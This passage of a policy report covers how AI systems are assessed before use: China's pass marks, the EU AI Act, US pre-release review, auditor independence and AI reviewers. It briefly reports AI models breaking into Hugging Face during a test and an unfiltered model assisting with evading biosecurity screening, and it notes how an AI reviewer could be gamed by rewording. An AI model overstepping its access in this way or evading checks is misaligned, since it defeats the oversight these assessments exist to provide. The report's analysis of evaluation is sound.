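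The delay also depends on the kind of study. Testing software on stored scans from several hospitals takes far less time than a randomised trial, and the FDA could reasonably require such testing for any device that suggests a diagnosis. Studies of patients' health could follow while hospitals use the device. Lee, Kramer and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. These would avoid most of the delay, provided that the FDA was willing to withdraw a device that hospitals had come to rely on.

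### China's pass marks

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can also keep a product off the market. Its rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, took effect in August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before it offers the public a service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. Tools that a company uses only internally are exempt.

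A technical standard issued in 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, sets numerical pass marks. A company assembles banks of questions, draws a random sample from each, and checks its model's responses.

| Question bank | Minimum number of questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test, covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
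| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Testing the model on questions it should answer is a good idea, because otherwise a company could do well on the tests by making the model refuse nearly everything.

A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%, so the company can be fairly sure that the model would give acceptable answers to about nine in ten questions from that bank. But a model whose true score is 89% has about a one-in-six chance of reaching a 90% pass mark. If the company can draw five separate samples, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 60%, so the regulator needs to know how many samples the company drew.

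The mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. If the sample covers the 31 risks evenly, there are about 32 questions on each, so a model could fail every question on three of the risks and still pass. A separate limit for each risk would prevent this, just as the benefits agency's limit for each group keeps the average from hiding a bad result for one group.

The score cannot be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use. The questions are deliberately risky, so a model that fails 10% of them may fail far less often on everyday requests, such as recipes. But the score can also understate failures, because the company can write the questions itself and train the model on similar ones, and a hostile user will look for questions that are not in the bank.

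A more basic problem is that the total score mixes obedience to censorship with protection from harm. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to subvert the state. A model that accurately described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably lose marks. Other categories cover discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A high score is therefore not good evidence of safety as most assessors outside China would define it.

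More than 300 services had registered by spring 2025. The regulator publishes the names of the services it registers but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous or harmless products it has stopped.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to many more kinds of decision, but it usually leaves the check to the company. The Act treats an AI system as *high-risk* if it has a safety role in a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. The benefits agency's automatic stop would be high-risk because it takes away benefits. The prompt probably would be too, because it scores individual people.

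Before selling such a system, the developer must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most uses on the list, including benefits, the developer follows a procedure called internal control, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces:

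1. Verify that the company's quality management system complies with the Act.
2. Examine the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. Verify that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after release, match the documentation.

This procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the law as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Such a body must assess certain biometric systems, for instance if the developer has not fully followed the official standards. AI in regulated products goes through the existing checks for those products, which may also involve an outside body.

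The developer of a fraud tool therefore both assesses it and decides whether to release it. Canada's questionnaire has the same weakness. National authorities can demand the documents later, order a system off the market, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine may make developers more careful, but an authority has to learn of a problem before it can impose one. The Act also requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a developer sets its own limit on wrongful flags and decides whether the tool meets it.

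Technical standards should eventually make the requirements more specific, and a developer that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

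The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
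| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

It was reasonable to delay requirements that nobody had explained in detail, but as a result there is no evidence yet on whether these self-checks prevent harm. For now, a supplier can sell a fraud tool in the EU without a conformity assessment, although other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

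Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Each must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

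The amount of computation is a practical trigger because it is easy to measure before anyone tests the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. The Commission can add a model to the category for other reasons.

A developer does not need permission to release a general-purpose model, but the Commission can demand information, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. There are no official standards for these models, and the Commission has not yet asked for any. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but the European Parliament notes that following the code does not bring the presumption of compliance that following official standards would.

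### Voluntary review in the United States

The US federal government asks developers of the most advanced models to volunteer. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure:

1. The government tests how capable a model is in cyber operations, using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
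2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of essential services such as power and banking.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Government systems that hold details of many advanced models also give spies and criminals a target.

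Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

People briefed on the framework described some of it to the press. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, employees would have limited access to them, and detailed logs would record who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release, which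 is good practice because results for an early version may not apply to the final one.

Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds because a developer cannot withdraw them after release. The exclusion may matter less while the strongest models are closed.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies, because officials had shown the framework to a selected group and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train models on them and the answers might help attackers. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts, and what happens after a bad result.

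### How the government stopped a release anyway

Ten days after the order, the government used export control law, rather than the order, to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release of its latest models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could have access to Mythos and Fable, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

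Anthropic cut off access to comply with the letter, which effectively took both models off the market, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary decided that safeguards were good enough for a list of trusted companies and agencies, writes Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic later made the models available again after working with the government on security.

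The government may have been right about the danger. But a power to refuse works best when developers know in advance what evidence they need, and export control law exists to keep technology from foreigners, not to decide whether a product is safe. The episode also makes "voluntary" a less convincing description, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its newest products for weeks has a strong reason to accept an invitation to take part.

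The government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and had earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month. It is unclear from these accounts what the reviewers found or whether the reviews changed anyone's plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for the process to rely on verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

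A review before release can also come too late. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released them. For models that can act on their own, the check may need to come before the developer gives them tools or internet access, and none of the order's steps covers that stage.

### When the government is the user

Federal agencies have to follow stricter rules for the AI they use themselves. The White House's budget office set these out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. They apply to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a serious effect on somebody's rights or safety. Before using it, an agency must:

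- test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, even if the supplier will not share the code or data
- write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the possible harms
- have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it
- get a named official to accept the remaining risk

Afterwards, the agency has to monitor the system, train the people who use it, and give those affected a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and after that they were to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

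These requirements would have caught much of what went wrong in Michigan. A reviewer who had not worked on MiDAS could have asked how a logic tree could establish intent. But MiDAS belonged to a state, and the memorandum binds only federal agencies. A federal office could also argue that a flag used only to choose which cases a caseworker reads first is not a "principal basis" for any decision. If caseworkers then confirmed nearly every flag, the tool would be making the decisions without having gone through the required checks.

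The agency's own chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct essential work. The officer has to report the waiver to the budget office, so someone outside the agency has a chance to object. The memorandum is also easy to replace. The government issued this one in 2025 to replace a version that was only a year old.

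## Choosing and equipping independent assessors

A law can require an assessment and still leave it to an *assessor* (the person or body that gathers or checks the evidence) who wants the tool approved. The EU mostly lets developers assess their own high-risk systems, and the American rules for federal agencies accept a reviewer from the same agency. An assessor who wants a particular answer can often get it by choosing easy tests. Even an honest assessor may miss problems if the developer shows them very little.

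### Who could do the work

The table describes the usual position of each kind of assessor, though there are exceptions in every row.

| Assessor | Access | Skill | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own reviewers | Nearly everything, including early versions | High on the algorithm, lower on the office that will use it | Days | Their employer wants to launch |
| Buyer | Its own cases and staff, but often not the code | High on the work, often low on statistics | Weeks | It may already have paid, or promised savings |
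| Paid auditors | Whatever the client allows | Varies widely | Weeks | The client chooses and pays them |
| State-backed testing institutes | Good if developers cooperate | High on dangerous abilities | Weeks | They need developers' goodwill and ministers' support |
| Regulators | Can often demand documents by law | Often short of technical staff | Months | Industry lobbies them and hires their staff |
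| Academics | Usually only what is public | High | Months or years | Many depend on industry grants |
| Journalists | Leaks, public records and people who were hurt | Good at finding cases, but often need help with data | Days to months, usually after launch | They need a striking story |

A developer's own reviewers know the most, but they can slant a result without falsifying anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, which owns Facebook. When Meta's researchers studied benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a result if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. Joint studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election were stricter and corrected for the number of comparisons. One found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The probability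 of a drop that large arising by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect. Both figures would have met the standard used for benefits. The correction is sound statistical practice, but a company that applies it only to studies of harm will find fewer significant harms.

Academics are freer, but a company can influence them without telling anyone what to write. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain, it can fund researchers whose methods already tend to favour its products. Those researchers then publish more and win promotion, and their methods spread.

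A buyer that watches its own staff use a tool may mistake their enthusiasm for a benefit. Colorado's labour department worked with Stanford researchers on a randomised trial of an AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit cases. Reviewers liked the tool, and the results compared well with past records. But *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that it saved no time compared with a control group. The department would probably have missed this had it relied on a staff survey.

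State-backed institutes can get versions of a model that customers never see. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It published the work on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, which was too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model on its first day. These institutes also depend on the government in power. Ho and colleagues report that in June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute and moved its focus from safety towards competitiveness and national security.

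Each kind of assessor lacks something, so combinations tend to work best. The test that exposed the flaws in Epic's sepsis model combined a hospital's own records with university researchers' skills. Journalists are a useful last resort because they find the people whom other tests left out.

### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence on auditor independence comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. An audit could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

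In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities to the reformed system.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
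| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit. They re-checked one reading in five at random, so if an auditor falsified ten readings, there was an 89% chance that they would re-measure at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

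Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms still reported more honestly under the reformed one. The false reports therefore came largely from the terms of the work, and replacing a few bad firms would not have solved the problem.

Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the fall. They risked the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

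Under Gujarat's usual system, auditors falsely reported nearly a third of readings as legal, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor who cheated. Policymakers often propose similar rules for AI auditors.

The trial tested all the changes as a package, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, and they argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a factory can offset the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings. The trial also covered only one heavily industrial state, and the effects might be smaller where auditing is already less corrupt.

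### What carries over to algorithms

A software company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a dye maker that does so, because auditors known to be lenient get more work. Random assignment and a common pool remove that reward in both industries.

Assessments of many algorithms should be easier to re-check than measurements of factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, but a fixed version of a fraud-detection tool usually gives the same score to the same claim. The developer has to keep a copy of that version, the test data and the code that ran the test so that a second assessor can repeat the work exactly.

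The weak point in the benefits agency's assessment is its own staff's decisions on the test claims, since every error rate depends on them. An outside assessor could pick 200 of those claims at random and decide them again from the full file. At two hours per claim and €40 an hour, this would cost €16,000, or about 3% of the agency's expected yearly gain from the tool. If staff had misjudged 2% of the claims, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of those mistakes.

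Other parts of the reform are harder to copy because Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants and reported them in a standard format, whereas an AI auditor often chooses what to test. The AI auditor could report every number accurately without having tested the algorithm on people with irregular earnings. Someone other than the auditor or the client therefore has to decide which tests are compulsory.

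A judgment is also harder to re-check than a measurement. If two experts disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, a second inspection can't settle it. Paying auditors to agree with the re-checker could do harm, because they would guess what the re-checker wanted to hear.

Random assignment also needs enough competent firms to choose from. Gujarat had 42 in the trial's first year. A pool that size may be achievable for fraud tools and hiring software, but few teams can test the most advanced AI models. If there were only three, choosing at random could give the hardest job to the least capable team.

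### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates hiring algorithms, in July 2023. An employer that uses such an algorithm to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an algorithm selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

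The law does not require employers to reach any particular ratio or to show that the tool picks good workers. A program that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1, so an employer could post excellent audit results for a tool that doesn't help it choose good workers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave other important choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

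Few employers published anything. A 2024 study by Groves and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), found only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies, under the city's rules, if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. An employer whose recruiters also read CVs can say it is exempt. When an employer posts no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt.

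In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches. In addition, 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and enforcement may improve because the department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

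The city is no stricter with its own agencies. A later comptroller's report found that agencies self-report their AI tools and that some risk assessments happen on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to City & State (2026).

New York's law lets employers hire their own auditors, as factories did in Gujarat, where the arrangement worked very badly. Nobody has shown that New York's auditors lied, and the larger failure seems to have been that so few employers commissioned or published an audit. Gujarat's reform did not solve that problem either, since about three in ten factories filed no report in a typical year under both the old and new systems. New York could require every large employer to state each year whether it uses a hiring algorithm and for what, and then check a random sample of the answers.

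### What assessors need

An assessor needs the right version of the algorithm and enough time with it. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, had both before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 26 October 2026 it received several versions, including one with the outside filters switched off and one with no biological safeguards at all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version without the filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Versions with full safeguards refused all of those requests, so testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

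SecureBio received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. OpenAI released the model four days after that, which left little time to change the plan if the findings had been more serious.

Several organisations said they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Professional testers could not easily tell whether they were getting the strong model or a weaker one under the same name, and on one benchmark the rate of fallback to another model was 100%. A developer may have good reasons to switch models as a safeguard, but it should tell testers which model produced each answer.

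At the benefits agency, the assessor would need access to the software, the files behind the test claims, the log of every stopped payment, and permission to talk to caseworkers without a manager in the room.

A contract can bar even the buyer from testing an AI system. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent American law school, with experts in AI governance on its staff, that was about to license a generative AI platform when it noticed a term forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school got the term removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests that the vendor may have included it by default and that buyers should at least ask for its removal. Federal guidance already requires agencies' AI contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. Ho and colleagues suggest that Congress or the White House budget office make "no testing" terms unenforceable in government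 contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

An assessor's right to test an algorithm is much less useful if the assessor can't publish the results. If the developer can veto the report, the public will hear mostly about the tests that went well. An assessor might still reasonably give the developer time to fix a dangerous fault before publishing, and leave out details that would help an attacker.

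Outsiders with no contract need legal protection. Testing a model for faults may break its terms of use, and the company could close the tester's account or sue. A legislature could bar companies from doing either to people who test in good faith, respect private data and report faults to the company first. Employees need protection too, because technology companies' scientists are generally bound by confidentiality agreements, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note, and need approval to publish.

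A lack of money and trained staff is often the main limit on assessment. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation, according to Ho and colleagues. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses that affect people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentioned none of them. The department reported that one system, which flags travellers and cargo as possible threats, beat its target on every measure. Those measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not the rate of false alarms.

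### Proposals for new institutions

Ho and colleagues propose a nonprofit for AI modelled on MDRC, which the Ford Foundation and federal agencies created in the 1970s to run randomised trials of social programmes. It would develop standards and test AI tools in real offices, and donors could set up a fund for trials that agencies cannot afford. They also point to the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small central team that completed more than 120 evaluations across the US government from 2015, partly with experts on temporary assignment. The office no longer exists under the second Trump administration. A nonprofit with its own endowment would be harder for a government to close, though it would need rules to keep AI companies from becoming its main donors.

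Britain put more trust in the market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies selling AI assurance (checking AI systems and reporting on whether people can trust them). It valued the industry at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI were reduced. Independent firms made up only a small part of the industry. The government's website now labels the roadmap as published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The policy has not necessarily been dropped, but the roadmap cannot be taken as the new government's commitment.

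Growth is a poor measure of whether an assurance market works. In Gujarat, competition among auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. A government that wants honest assurance should first decide who picks the auditor and who re-checks the work.

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered" model and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for the most advanced models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. They are less independent of the government, because defence agencies fund several of them and may want to use the model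 under review.

Another proposal is to grade audits by how much assurance they provide. At the lowest level, an auditor might read only the developer's documents. A higher level could require tests of the released model, and the highest could include interviews with staff and access to internal data and versions of the model without safeguards. Customers could then tell whether an "audited" product had undergone a two-day review of paperwork or a three-month investigation. Many developers would buy the cheapest grade and advertise it, so a gatekeeper should specify the grade that each use requires.

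Cost is a fair objection, especially for small companies. A levy that rises with a company's sales could fund the common pool without charging a start-up as much as Google. Critics also fear delay. Ho and colleagues reply that evaluation can speed up the spread of good tools, because buyers learn which ones work. That is plausible, but they don't measure this effect.

Developers also have secrets to protect, such as a model's weights and the details of a working attack. Assessors can protect much of this information by working on the developer's machines and leaving dangerous details out of their published conclusions. There is less reason to hide how long the assessors had or which tests the developer refused to allow.

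*Capture*, in which an assessor comes to serve the interests of the people it assesses, is harder to prevent. Dependence on a developer for fees can cause it, and so can dependence for access. An institute that tests models only by invitation may soften a report so that it is invited again. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. A shortage of skilled assessors makes capture worse, since the people best able to assess an advanced model could often earn far more by working for its developer. Gujarat's reformers had to nearly double the usual fee to cover proper work. Experts on loan from universities could fill some of the gap, provided that they agree not to join a company for a year or two after assessing it.

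### Whether AI can review the evidence

AI could ease the shortage of skilled reviewers if its judgment were good enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

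Baig and colleagues found that the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When many models are tested, the top score is also partly due to luck.

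People found the task difficult too. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Discussing them and keeping only the confident judgments raised it to 68%, and requiring a clear gap in scores helped raise it further. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That may be right, and a model that could search the literature might do better. For now, the results are a good reason not to let a model decide whether a safety case is convincing.

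Much of an assessor's work is easier to verify than a research proposal. A model could recalculate every confidence interval in the agency's safety case, list any assertions in it that lack evidence, and search for claimants who appear in both the data used to build the algorithm and the data used to test it. A person can check each fault the model reports.

Faults that the model misses are a bigger problem, because nobody sees them. The agency could estimate how often this happens by planting 20 errors in a copy of the safety case and counting how many the model finds. If it finds 18, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 70% and 97%, which would make it a useful assistant but a poor replacement for the human assessor.

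Using an AI reviewer can also create a conflict of interest. A reviewer made by the company under assessment may share the blind spots of the model it reviews, and the company controls how the reviewer is trained. The agency should use another company's model where it can. It should also keep whoever writes the safety case from testing drafts on the same reviewer, since they could keep rewording the weak parts until the model stopped flagging them.
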